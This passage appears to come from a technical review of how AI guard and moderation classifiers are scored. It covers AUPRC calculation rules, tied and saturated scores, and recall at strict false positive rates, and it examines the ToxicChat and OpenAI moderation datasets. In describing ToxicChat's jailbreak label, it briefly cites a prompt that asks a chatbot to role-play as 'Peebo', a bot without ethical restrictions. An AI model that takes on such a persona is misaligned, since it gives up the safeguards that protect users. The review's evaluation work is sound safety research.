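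The choice of rule would change GPT-4's rank in Xie and colleagues' comparison. With straight lines, GPT-4's score of 0.66 would be higher than Llama Guard's 0.635 and the OpenAI endpoint's 0.604. With steps, its score of 0.41 would be lower than every published score, including Perspective API's 0.487. Neither score measures how well GPT-4 could rank prompts if its probabilities were available. Using steps means treating all prompts with the same answer as equally suspicious, while using straight lines means assuming an order among them that GPT-4 didn't provide.

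The error from joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines is clearest for a useless classifier. If every ToxicChat prompt gets the same score, the line runs from a precision of 1 down to 0.071, and the area under it is 0.54. Average precision gives 0.071, the chance level.

Straight lines distort AUPRC much less when every message has its own score. In the ten-message example from the first section, average precision, which uses steps, is 0.72, while straight lines and curved interpolation both give 0.68. Steps give the highest value here because they use the precision just after each harmful message rather than averaging it with the lower precision just before. The gap shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 362 harmful prompts and no tied scores, steps and straight lines can't differ by more than about 0.003.

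### Software that gives conflicting values

Researchers usually use whichever joining rule is built into their software. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten tools, which they estimate have been used in more than 3,000 published studies. Some tools draw straight lines through ties, some always start the curve at a precision of 1, and one breaks ties by the order in which the examples appear in the input file.

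Their first test resembles the GPT-4 example. They built a yes-or-no classifier for whether a blood cell is of a certain type, and ran all ten tools on the same predictions. The tools gave six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining the points on the curve with straight lines gave the highest. Most of the tools gave the same AUROC.

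The differences also changed the rankings in two contests. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one team came first in three of the calculations, tenth in four and last in seven. In a contest to find which genes control which others, one entry ranked second with one tool and 25th out of 29 with another.

Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines, and that they report the tool, its version and the joining method. Naming only the tool isn't enough, because scikit-learn can calculate either average precision, in which Chen and colleagues found no faults, or the area under a curve drawn with straight lines. Xie and colleagues say they used scikit-learn with its default settings, so it's unclear which of the two they calculated.

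Some evaluations of guard models still use straight lines. Chu and colleagues used them to evaluate TWGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3 that they trained on Taiwanese prompts. On a test set in which 20% of prompts were harmful, TWGuard had an AUPRC of 0.970, compared with 0.654 for the original model. TWGuard's yes-or-no answers alone, with a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 94.0%, would give an AUPRC of 0.97 with straight lines and 0.94 with steps. The improvement over the original model is far too large for the joining rule to explain, but the 0.970 is almost no evidence that TWGuard's scores rank prompts better than its yes-or-no answers do.

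### Ties and saturated scores

Even a guard that provides probabilities can produce ties. Many guards give nearly all messages scores close to 0 or 1, which researchers call saturation. Because computers store probabilities with limited precision, a score very close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. In the common 32-bit format, this happens once the logit of "unsafe" exceeds the logit of "safe" by about 17. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for running language models, it happens once the difference exceeds about 6. Computers can store probabilities near 0 much more finely, so rounding mostly creates ties among the messages with the highest scores, which a strict threshold has to separate. Ranking messages by the difference in logits largely avoids the problem, provided the software hasn't already rounded the logits too coarsely.

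When many messages tie for the top score, a model can have a fairly high AUPRC but catch no harmful messages at a low false positive rate. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 1,000 benign messages, and a guard gives a score of 1 to 80 of the harmful ones and 20 of the benign ones. Those 100 flags have a precision of 80% and a recall of 80%, so average precision is at least 0.64. But any threshold that catches a harmful message also flags at least 20 benign ones, which is too many for an operator who can accept a false positive rate of only 1%, or ten benign messages.

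*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a similar loss in a saturated reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters, which kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate. At its default threshold, the guard detected harmful responses almost as well as ResponseGuard, the guard proposed in the paper, with an average F1 of 76.6% against 77.3%.

ResponseGuard scores a conversation without generating an answer, by comparing a numerical summary of the conversation with learned examples of safe and harmful content. Its formula keeps the log-odds between −10 and 10, so its scores can reach exactly 0 or 1 only through rounding. The experiments used bfloat16, so rounding may explain part of the other guard's saturation. They also covered only one reasoning guard, so it's hard to say how much of the loss comes from reasoning itself.

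### Reasoning and recall at strict thresholds

Chegini and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by running the same models with and without it. The two tasks were detecting unsafe prompts or responses and detecting answers that contradict their source material. The models included general language models, reasoning models and versions fine-tuned for each task. The researchers read the probabilities of the two possible labels either immediately or after the model had written its reasoning.

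Reasoning generally raised accuracy but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the safety results for two models. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba, and its "stated confidence" is a number from 0 to 100 that it writes in its answer.

| Model and test | Score | Recall at 1% without reasoning | Recall at 1% with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, average | Token probability | 40.0% | 13.8% |
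| QwQ-32B, average | Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| QwQ-32B, average | Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |
| QwQ-32B, ToxicChat | Token probability | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| QwQ-32B, ToxicChat | Stated confidence | 25.8% | 28.3% |

The loss is easy to miss at the default threshold of 0.5. On ToxicChat, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 88.4% of harmful prompts at that threshold, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. When Chegini and colleagues set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught 27.3%. On XSTest responses, the same change reduced recall from 97.4% to zero.

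They attribute the loss to overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the model's probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as it reasoned. The average over all false positives also rose, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A false positive is by definition a harmless message with a final score above 0.5, so scores that started low had to rise.

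Extreme scores alone don't remove any operating points if the order stays the same, so the loss must come from ties or from safe messages moving up among the highest scores. Chegini and colleagues' log-odds plots support the second explanation, at least for QwQ-32B, because more safe examples had very high scores with reasoning. Switching from probabilities to logits would not fix that.

Ties probably explain much of the poor result for stated confidence. It ranked messages similarly to the token probabilities, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, yet its recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero on five of the nine safety tests without reasoning and on four with it. A model that writes its confidence as a number tends to reuse a few values. If it gives more than 1% of benign messages its highest value, any threshold that flags messages will exceed the limit, so recall at that limit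 is zero.

Two remedies improved recall. The first was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised the recall of QwQ-32B with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false positive rate, although models without reasoning still did better overall. The second was to average the scores obtained with and without reasoning. On one set of questions about COVID-19, recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. This set is an exception to the main finding, since reasoning helped there even at a strict threshold. Chegini and colleagues demonstrated the averaging on checking answers against sources, so its benefit for toxicity detection is less certain.

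### Why does Llama Guard have several AUPRCs on ToxicChat?

Three of the papers discussed so far tested the original Llama Guard on ToxicChat and got AUPRCs from 0.626 to 0.701. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) reports a fourth value, from testing Llama Guard as a baseline for its own guard models. The papers also report different results for the OpenAI endpoint, which is useful for comparison because researchers don't give it instructions.

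| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues | 0.626 | 0.588 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.635 | 0.604 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 0.664 | (quoted from Inan and colleagues) |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.701 | 0.631 |

No one has published an experiment that changes one factor at a time, so what follows is inference.

The rule for joining points on the curve is unlikely to explain much. Unless many scores are tied, steps and straight lines give AUPRCs that differ by at most about 0.003 on a test set of this size. Hu and colleagues seem not to have drawn straight lines through ties, which could have inflated the highest figure. They reported an AUPRC of 0.714 for their refusal detector with one reply per prompt, which had an accuracy of 78% on a balanced test set. Straight lines from a precision of 1 would give any yes-or-no classifier with that accuracy on such a test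 set an AUPRC of at least 0.83.

The published operating points also show that the rankings differed. Xie and colleagues reported a precision of 74.4% and a recall of 39.6%, which imply a false positive rate of about 1.0%. Hu and colleagues measured a recall of 49.7% at a 1% false positive rate. Different methods of calculating the area could not produce this gap of ten percentage points in recall.

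The prompt is a more likely cause. Llama Guard reads a list of forbidden categories along with each message. Inan and colleagues replaced the default list with a short description of ToxicChat's own categories, while Ghosh and colleagues kept the default list and got an AUPRC 0.038 higher. Hu and colleagues also used the default instructions. Changing the prompt had an effect of similar size on the OpenAI moderation dataset, where Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.837 with the default list, 0.847 with the dataset's categories and 0.872 when they added examples. If the prompt is the cause, the default list works better than the dataset's own categories on ToxicChat, the reverse of what Inan and colleagues found on the OpenAI data.

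But the prompt can't explain why the endpoint's AUPRC was also higher in Hu and colleagues' test than in Inan and colleagues' test, by 0.043. ToxicChat has had more than one release, and a difference in labels between releases could have raised both classifiers' AUPRC. OpenAI may also have changed the endpoint's model between the tests, but that would not have affected Llama Guard's AUPRC.

If the dataset caused the whole 0.043 difference and the prompt caused the 0.038 difference, together they would account for 0.081, slightly more than the 0.075 between the lowest and highest Llama Guard figures. The dataset and prompt could plausibly explain the gap, but the close match could be a coincidence, since Ghosh and colleagues may also have used different labels or software from Inan and colleagues. How the score was extracted probably mattered little, because Hu and colleagues found that Llama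 Guard always answered "safe" or "unsafe".

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers. Llama Guard beat the endpoint by 0.03 to 0.07 in all three papers that tested both. But comparing Llama Guard's 0.626 from Inan and colleagues with the endpoint's 0.631 from Hu and colleagues would make the endpoint look slightly better.

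## What do scores on ToxicChat show?

ToxicChat is a sample of what people typed into one chatbot over two weeks in spring 2023. Harmful prompts are about as rare in the sample as in that chatbot's traffic, so it is more realistic than a test set in which half the prompts are harmful. But it is easy to compare ToxicChat scores wrongly, because researchers use two different releases of the labels, set thresholds in different ways, and in some cases use only part of the test split.

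### Collecting and labeling the prompts

Lin and colleagues took a random sample of conversations with the Vicuna demo from March 30 to April 12, 2023, and kept only the first prompt of each. They dropped prompts of fewer than three words and nearly all non-English prompts, and masked personal details such as phone numbers.

Four of the researchers labeled prompts as toxic or non-toxic. Their definition covers offensive, sexist and hateful language and some other undesired content. Two of them read each prompt, and the group discussed every disagreement. They also had GPT-4 check the prompts they had labeled non-toxic for any toxic ones they had missed.

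A second label marks jailbreaks. In one example, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a bot called Peebo that has no ethical restrictions.

The finished dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.10% are harmful and 1.75% are jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues randomly split it into training and test halves.

### The Perspective filter

People did not read all 10,166 prompts. To save work, Lin and colleagues let Google's Perspective API label the most obviously benign ones:

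1. The four annotators labeled a trial set of 720 prompts by hand and found 7.22% of them toxic.
2. The researchers scored the same prompts with Perspective and with the OpenAI moderation endpoint, and sorted them into groups by score. They then worked out how many of the lowest-scoring prompts they could call benign if they accepted 1% errors in each group. The answer was 61% for Perspective and 40% for the endpoint, so they chose Perspective.
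3. They set the cutoff at a Perspective score of about 0.037. (The paper prints it as "1e-1.43", which presumably means 10 to the power of −1.43.) On the trial set, this missed one of 48 toxic prompts.
4. They applied the cutoff to a first batch of 7,599 prompts. It labeled 4,668 of them benign, and people labeled the other 2,931.
5. People labeled a second batch of 2,756 prompts to enlarge the test set.
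6. After removing unsuitable prompts from both batches, they had 10,166. According to Lin and colleagues' blog post about the dataset, people had labeled 5,634 of these.

The second batch seems to be unfiltered. If 7.1% of the first batch was harmful, it contained about 540 harmful prompts, which leaves about 180 in the second batch, or 6.6% of that batch. If the easy benign prompts had been filtered out, about 18% of the second batch would have been harmful. The human-labeled part therefore still contains many easy prompts.

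The trial also showed the difference between ranking prompts and classifying them at a threshold. Lin and colleagues found that higher scores generally meant a higher chance of toxicity, but no threshold on either service separated toxic from benign prompts well. Using Perspective's scores, they could clear about 60% of prompts with one known miss. But when they later flagged prompts at Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7, they caught fewer than 3% of the harmful ones.

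### What changes without the filtered prompts

Lin and colleagues say their precision and recall figures cover only the human-labeled part of the test half. They argue that including the prompts Perspective cleared would have little or no effect on a model's overall assessment. This is roughly true for some metrics but false for others.

*Granite Guardian* (2024), the report on IBM's guard models, uses only the human-labeled part, which has 2,491 benign prompts and all 362 harmful ones. This leaves out the 2,230 filtered prompts, all benign, so the share of harmful prompts rises from 7.1% to 12.7%.

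At a 10% false positive rate, the OpenAI endpoint catches 312 of the harmful prompts in the full half and wrongly flags 472 benign ones. Its results on the human-labeled part depend on how many of those 472 are among the removed prompts. The table shows two cases.

| | Full test half | Human-labeled part, if no removed prompt was flagged | Human-labeled part, if removed prompts were flagged as often as the rest |
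|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 4,721 | 2,491 | 2,491 |
| False positives | 472 | 472 | 249 |
| Recall | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% | 56% |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Most classifiers are probably closer to the middle column, because they rarely flag prompts that Perspective scores below 0.037. The middle column is exact for Perspective at any threshold above 0.037, where precision stays the same even though prevalence has nearly doubled.

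The formula for recomputing precision at a new prevalence would instead predict the values in the last column, because it doesn't account for Perspective having picked out the easy benign prompts.

Removing a benign prompt raises average precision only if the classifier scored that prompt higher than at least one harmful one. The effect should be small for a good classifier and larger for a poor one, which scores some harmful prompts as low as the easy benign ones.

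Recall at a fixed false positive rate changes more. A limit of 1% allows 47 false positives on the full half but only 24 on the human-labeled part, so the same classifier has to use a stricter threshold and usually catches fewer toxic messages. The accuracy of a classifier that flags nothing also falls, from 92.9% to 87.3%.

Papers regularly use both versions of the test set. Hu and colleagues tested on the full half. *WildGuard* (2024), *ExpGuard* (2026) and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) each introduce a guard model and list the 2,853 human-labeled prompts as their test set. An F1 score from one of these three papers can be higher than one measured on the full half solely because the smaller set is missing benign prompts.

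### The 1123 and 0124 releases

The labels have two releases, 1123 (November 2023) and 0124 (January 2024). This table compares their counts with those in the original paper, some of which have to be calculated from rounded percentages.

| | Harmful, whole dataset | Jailbreaks, whole dataset | Harmful, test half | Jailbreaks, test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 722 | 178 | 366 | 86 |
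| Release 1123 | not published | not published | 366 | not published |
| Release 0124 | 746 | 204 | 362 | 91 |

The figure for 1123 is inferred from the precision and recall values that Xie and colleagues published for that release. They did not give a count, but all the values fit exactly 366 harmful prompts. The full counts for 0124 come from Hu and colleagues. They did not name the release they used, but their count of 362 harmful test prompts matches 0124.

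Some papers count a prompt as harmful if it is labeled either toxic or a jailbreak. This makes no difference in the 0124 test half, because every jailbreak there is also labeled toxic.

The net change of four harmful prompts in the test half is small, though more labels could have changed in opposite directions. The choice of release matters more because classifiers changed at the same time. The OpenAI endpoint had an AUPRC of 0.604 on 1123 and 0.631 on 0124. Lin and colleagues published the second figure in a model card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where they also note that OpenAI updated the endpoint on January 25, 2024. The new labels alone may therefore not explain the rise.

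### The original results from 2023

Lin and colleagues tested two public services and two open models at fixed thresholds. They also trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, separately on ToxicChat's training half and on each of six other datasets. They averaged each version's results over five runs. The table includes three of the seven versions.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
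|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint, own flag | 84.3% | 11.7% | 0.21 | 10.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 0.35 | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 0.12 | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 0.28 | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% | 0.52 | 32.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 0.72 | 83.5% |

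Perspective's precision of 90.9% is based on 11 flagged prompts, ten of which were harmful. When Xie and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5, Perspective caught 54 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 34 benign ones, for a precision of 61.4%.

HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, did worse than chance, flagging roughly 89% of the benign prompts and only 77% of the harmful ones. It caught about 283 of 366 harmful prompts with a precision of 6.3%, so it flagged about 4,500 prompts in total.

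This result also can't come from the human-labeled part of the test half, which has only about 2,850 prompts. HateBERT's precision there would have been about 10% even if it had flagged every benign prompt. At least HateBERT's row must therefore cover the full test half, despite the paper's description. Perspective's row would be the same on either set, and the endpoint's probably would be too.

RoBERTa's performance depended heavily on its training data. It did best when trained on ToxicChat itself, and second best when trained on ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive conversations with earlier chatbots. Lin and colleagues conclude that toxicity in chatbot prompts differs from toxicity on social media, where people state their views directly instead of asking questions or giving instructions. Training on all six other datasets together gave an F1 of only 0.43, lower than training on ConvAbuse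 alone. Adding Vicuna's reply to the input raised F1 only slightly, from 0.721 to 0.726.

The 83.5% for jailbreaks may be too high, since people copy popular jailbreaks from each other. *WildChat* (2024), a study of a million conversations with ChatGPT, identified seven prominent jailbreak prompts and counted how many different users had tried each. A random split can put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets, so a model may recognize a jailbreak it saw in training. Hu and colleagues grouped similar prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M before splitting the data, and kept each group on one side.

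Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the Perspective tests. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will close the service after December 31, 2026 and will not directly help users migrate. ToxicChat's labels will still work, but nobody will be able to extend the dataset with the same filter or check how a later Perspective model would have sorted the prompts.

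### Scores from 2025 and 2026

ToxicChat is still in use. For example, *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* evaluates OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models on it. The most important thing to know about a recent score is whether the model was trained on ToxicChat. The first table lists models that were, including two from 2024 for comparison. "Own answer" means the F1 is calculated from the label the model wrote, with no adjustable threshold.

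| Trained on ToxicChat | Year | AUPRC | F1 | Threshold for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 2024 | 0.913 | not reported | none |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | 2024 | 0.885 | 0.822 | own answer |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 2025 | not reported | 0.748 | own answer |
| ARBITER, ToxicChat version | 2026 | not reported | 0.823 | own answer |

Lin and colleagues trained ToxicChat-T5-Large themselves. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces ARBITER, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that writes the best case for a prompt being safe, then the best case for it being unsafe, and then chooses between them. GuardReasoner's training data comes from several sources, including ToxicChat.

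The second table lists models whose developers don't report training on ToxicChat.

| Not known to have trained on ToxicChat | Year tested | AUPRC | F1 | Threshold for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 2026 | 0.905 | 0.690 | 0.5 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 2026 | 0.845 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2026 | 0.838 | 0.706 | 0.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 2026 | 0.820 | 0.768 | 0.5 |
| GradCoo | 2025 | 0.789 | 0.745 | fixed in advance, value not given |
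| ARBITER, AEGIS 2.0 version | 2026 | not reported | 0.718 | own answer |

The first four rows come from Lek and colleagues, who note that some guards' training data is not public. Even a guard that never saw ToxicChat's labels may have seen some of its prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Lin and colleagues describe as a source of more conversations from the same demo. GradCoo is from *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used the 1123 release. GradCoo compares the gradients a prompt produces in Llama 2 with those of a few safe and unsafe examples, so it needs almost no training data.

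Among models trained on ToxicChat, F1 has hardly changed since January 2024. ARBITER, which has 8 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning, scores 0.001 higher than the much older T5 model. The reasoning adds little to that score. Islam and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on ToxicChat to give its verdict without reasoning, and its F1 was 0.813.

The choice of training data matters far more. On ToxicChat's test set, the same Llama model with the same reasoning method had an F1 of 0.823 after training on ToxicChat, 0.718 after training on AEGIS 2.0 and 0.680 after training on WildGuardMix. On WildGuardMix's test set, the version trained on ToxicChat scored 0.734 and the version trained on WildGuardMix scored 0.891. A model trained on ToxicChat's training half partly learns what these four annotators counted as toxic, which may not help on a service with other rules.

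Qwen3Guard 4B has an AUPRC of 0.905, which almost matches MULI's and is 0.02 higher than ToxicChat-T5-Large's, yet its F1 is 0.13 lower than the T5 model's. It ranks ToxicChat prompts about as well as models trained on the dataset, but the threshold of 0.5 lowers its F1.

Thresholds also differ within a single table of results. Islam and colleagues list an F1 of 0.614 for the OpenAI endpoint, three times what Lin and colleagues measured in 2023. The same F1 appears on the Hugging Face model card for a threshold of 0.02. At that threshold, the endpoint caught 253 of 362 harmful prompts with a precision of 55%. The improvement over 2023 therefore reflects a much lower threshold as well as an updated model.

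### What the dataset can show about live traffic

On prevalence, ToxicChat directly shows only that about 7% of the first prompts people sent to the Vicuna demo in those two weeks were harmful by these annotators' standards. The figure excludes very short prompts and non-English prompts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that data from busier services such as ChatGPT would better represent chatbot users, but they had no access to it.

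For a similar service with similar traffic, precision on the full test half is a fair estimate of precision in use. If harmful prompts are rarer, an operator can estimate precision from the lower prevalence and the full half's recall and false positive rate. Hu and colleagues' detector MULI caught 81% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, so at a prevalence of 1% about 45% of its flags would be correct. The human-labeled part is unsuitable for this calculation because it mostly leaves out the easy benign prompts found in live traffic. The same threshold could have a false positive rate of up to 1.9% on that part, which would lower the estimate to 30%.

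ToxicChat is too small to support claims about very strict filters. MULI's recall was 42.5% at a 0.1% false positive rate, but that rate allows only about five benign prompts in the test half to be wrongly flagged.

ToxicChat scores also don't show which kinds of harm a classifier finds, because the dataset's labels distinguish only toxic prompts and jailbreaks. In the ChatGPT conversations in *WildChat*, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged were sexual. If ToxicChat's mix is similar, a classifier could score well on it and still miss most threats or requests for dangerous instructions.

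ToxicChat also covers only the first prompt of a conversation, so it misses users who lead a chatbot toward harmful content over several messages. It includes the chatbot's replies, but the labels apply to the prompts. Replies can also change when the model does. In *WildChat*'s logs, the share of toxic replies was higher than the share of toxic user messages in April and May 2023, then fell after OpenAI updated its model on June 27. Jailbreaks have presumably changed too, so a recall of 80% or 90% on jailbreaks from April 2023 is weak evidence of how well a classifier detects current ones.

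## What do scores on the OpenAI moderation dataset show?

The OpenAI moderation dataset contains 1,680 texts, about 31% of them harmful. OpenAI's own endpoint has a higher AUPRC on this dataset than on ToxicChat (0.87 against 0.63), but at a 1% false positive rate it catches a smaller share of the harmful texts than it does on ToxicChat. The difference in prevalence can explain almost all of the difference in AUPRC.

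### Texts and labels

OpenAI released the dataset with the endpoint in August 2022 (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). Markov and colleagues had trained and tested their classifier partly on texts from OpenAI's customers, but they could not share those texts for privacy and legal reasons. The public texts come instead from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and from language models. About 4% of them are not in English.

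Each text can have up to eight labels. Five cover broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. The other three cover severe forms of the first three categories, which are sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. Sex education, neutral descriptions of violence, and hate speech quoted for commentary count as benign.

Some of the dataset's labels are missing. In *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), OpenAI explains that when a text's entry leaves out a category, "we do not know the label".

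A Hugging Face user, AllanK24, published a version of the dataset that labels each text safe or unsafe. It has 522 unsafe texts and 1,158 safe ones, a prevalence of 31.1%. The recall figures from Hu and colleagues fit this count, since the 31.99% they report for the endpoint at a 1% false positive rate is 167 out of 522. The 31.1% prevalence is more than four times ToxicChat's and about nine times the 3.4% in OpenAI's random sample of live traffic.

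ToxicChat's two releases of labels have no counterpart here. As of January 2025, OpenAI had not changed the dataset's repository since August 2022.

### Merging eight labels into one

Researchers who test guard models usually merge the labels. AllanK24 counted a text as unsafe if any of its original labels was 1 and as safe if all were 0. The two groups total 1,680 texts, so this version keeps those with missing labels.

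A missing label doesn't matter if another label is 1, but if all the known labels are 0, merging treats the missing one as 0 and counts the text as safe. More than 522 texts could therefore be harmful. Any harmful texts among the 1,158 "safe" ones count as false positives when a classifier flags them. A 1% false positive rate allows only 11 false positives, so 11 such texts with high scores would be enough to reach that limit.

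Merging also hides some mistakes. If a classifier gives a violent threat a high score for harassment but a low one for violence, the result is correct under the merged label but a miss under the violence label alone.

The merged task also has more positives than any single category, which raises the chance-level AUPRC. In 2023, Inan and colleagues measured a merged AUPRC of 0.856 for the endpoint, higher than seven of the eight category scores that Markov and colleagues had published for an earlier model.

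### One-versus-all and one-versus-benign scoring

Scoring one category at a time requires deciding how to treat texts that are harmful in some other way. Inan and colleagues describe two options. One-versus-all scoring counts every text outside the category as a negative, including the other harmful ones. One-versus-benign scoring leaves out the other harmful texts and counts only benign texts as negatives.

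The choice can greatly change precision. In an invented example, 50 texts in this dataset are harmful in one category, 472 are harmful only in other ways, and 1,158 are benign. A classifier for that category flags 40 of the 50 texts in it, 60 of the 472 otherwise harmful texts, and 10 of the 1,158 benign ones.

| | One-versus-all | One-versus-benign |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives | 1,630 | 1,158 |
| False positives | 70 | 10 |
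| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 36% | 80% |
| Chance level of AUPRC | 3.0% | 4.1% |

Prevalence barely differs between the columns, but precision more than doubles because one-versus-benign scoring drops the negatives that the classifier most often gets wrong. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring can produce optimistic results.

They nevertheless used it for the commercial services in their category comparisons, because a service with fixed categories can't be set to check only for criminal planning, for example. They scored Llama Guard by the stricter one-versus-all method, since its prompt can be limited to one category. The commercial services were scored by the easier method, so Llama Guard's lead over them on Meta's own test set is, if anything, understated.

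*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a third way of choosing negatives on four other moderation datasets. It pairs each text only with categories from the list that the text's annotators used, so that no text counts as a negative for a category its annotators never considered. For example, a response labeled as cybercrime is a positive for cybercrime and a negative for physical harm, because both categories are on the same list.

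### AUPRC by category

Markov and colleagues compared their 2022 model with Perspective API on the public texts. In June 2026, OpenAI published AUPRC values that it had measured for the endpoint's current model when it released that model in September 2024.

| Category | Perspective API, 2022 | OpenAI's 2022 model | OpenAI's 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.871 | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Self-harm | no score | 0.807 | 0.841 |
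| Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Sexual, involving minors | no score | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Hateful threats | no score | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Harassment | 0.390 | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Graphic violence | no score | 0.606 | 0.822 |

The Perspective figures for sexual content and harassment are rough, because its categories match OpenAI's only approximately.

The scores alone don't establish that the 2022 model was much better at recognizing sexual content than graphic violence, because each category has its own chance level. That level is the number of positives divided by the number of texts that have a label for the category. Markov and colleagues don't publish these counts, so readers can't tell from the table alone how far each score is above chance.

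The number of positives in a category could greatly affect precision. With 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate, precision would be 91% in a category with 250 positives but below 50% in one with 25.

The three severe categories show the direction of the effect, even without the counts. Graphic violence is a kind of violence, so it should have fewer positives than violence overall. The same goes for hateful threats within hate, and for content involving minors within sexual content. In all three pairs, the 2022 model has a lower AUPRC for the severe category. Rarity alone would produce this pattern, but the severe categories also have harder negatives. For example, ordinary violence is a negative for graphic violence and is easily confused with it.

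The improvement from 2022 to 2024 is also hard to interpret because the largest gains are for graphic violence (0.216), harassment (0.213) and violence (0.138), the three categories whose definitions OpenAI had clearly changed. Violence used to mean content that promotes or glorifies violence, and now covers anything that depicts death, violence or injury. Graphic violence no longer has to be "extreme". If OpenAI relabeled the texts to match, there would be more positives and a higher chance level, so the scores could rise without any improvement in the ranking. Where the definitions stayed nearly the same, three scores changed by no more than about 0.02, self-harm rose by 0.034, and sexual content involving minors rose by 0.108, which is the best evidence of real progress.

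OpenAI's 2026 document links to the public dataset, but OpenAI must have used more than the public labels. The document gives scores for 13 categories, including illicit advice and threatening harassment, while the public labels cover only eight.

Scores on public text can also be a poor guide to a company's own traffic. Markov and colleagues trained one classifier on about 90,000 public texts, including Common Crawl pages labeled by OpenAI's annotators, and tested it on production traffic. Its AUPRC was 0.698 for sexual content, 0.417 for hate and only 0.063 for self-harm. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labeled production texts to the training data raised these scores to 0.943, 0.843 and 0.621. Markov and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to production texts being usually much longer than public ones and often containing several worked examples for a language model to imitate.

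### Why is AUPRC higher here than on ToxicChat?

Hu and colleagues ran the endpoint on both datasets, using its highest category score for each text. The table gives recall at three false positive rates, and the precision calculated from these figures. The fifth column shows what precision on the OpenAI dataset would be if 7.1% of its texts were harmful, as in ToxicChat.

| False positive rate | Recall, OpenAI dataset | Recall, ToxicChat | Precision, OpenAI dataset | The same at 7.1% prevalence | Precision, ToxicChat |
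|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.1% | 6.1% | 99% | 92% | 82% |
| 1% | 32.0% | 39.0% | 94% | 71% | 75% |
| 10% | 82.4% | 86.2% | 79% | 39% | 40% |

At a 10% false positive rate, the endpoint's precision is about twice as high on the OpenAI dataset as on ToxicChat. At equal prevalence, its precision is slightly higher on ToxicChat.

The same calculation extends to the whole precision-recall curve. Based on the published recall figures alone, the endpoint's AUPRC at 7.1% prevalence could be anywhere between about 0.42 and 0.79. A more exact estimate requires an assumption about the ROC curve between the published points, commonly that it is a straight line when both axes are converted to quantiles of the normal distribution. At the dataset's real prevalence, this assumption gives an AUPRC of 0.88, close to the 0.87 that Hu and colleagues measured. At 7.1% it gives about 0.63, which is also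 the endpoint's score on ToxicChat. The estimate could be off by a few hundredths, but prevalence would still explain most of the 0.24 difference between the two datasets' scores.

The OpenAI dataset has the better ranking at the very top, but ToxicChat's is better by the time the false positive rate reaches 1%. On the OpenAI dataset, 61 of the 522 harmful texts (11.7%) score higher than every benign one, compared with only 10 of 362 (2.8%) on ToxicChat, so a few benign ToxicChat prompts must have very high scores.

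It is surprising that the endpoint doesn't do better on the OpenAI dataset, because OpenAI trained it on similar data with the same kinds of labels. The most likely reason is that the texts are hard to classify. *AEGIS* notes that many are borderline. A service whose benign traffic is mostly coding questions and homework would probably see a lower false positive rate at the same threshold.

### When a classifier's policy differs from the labels

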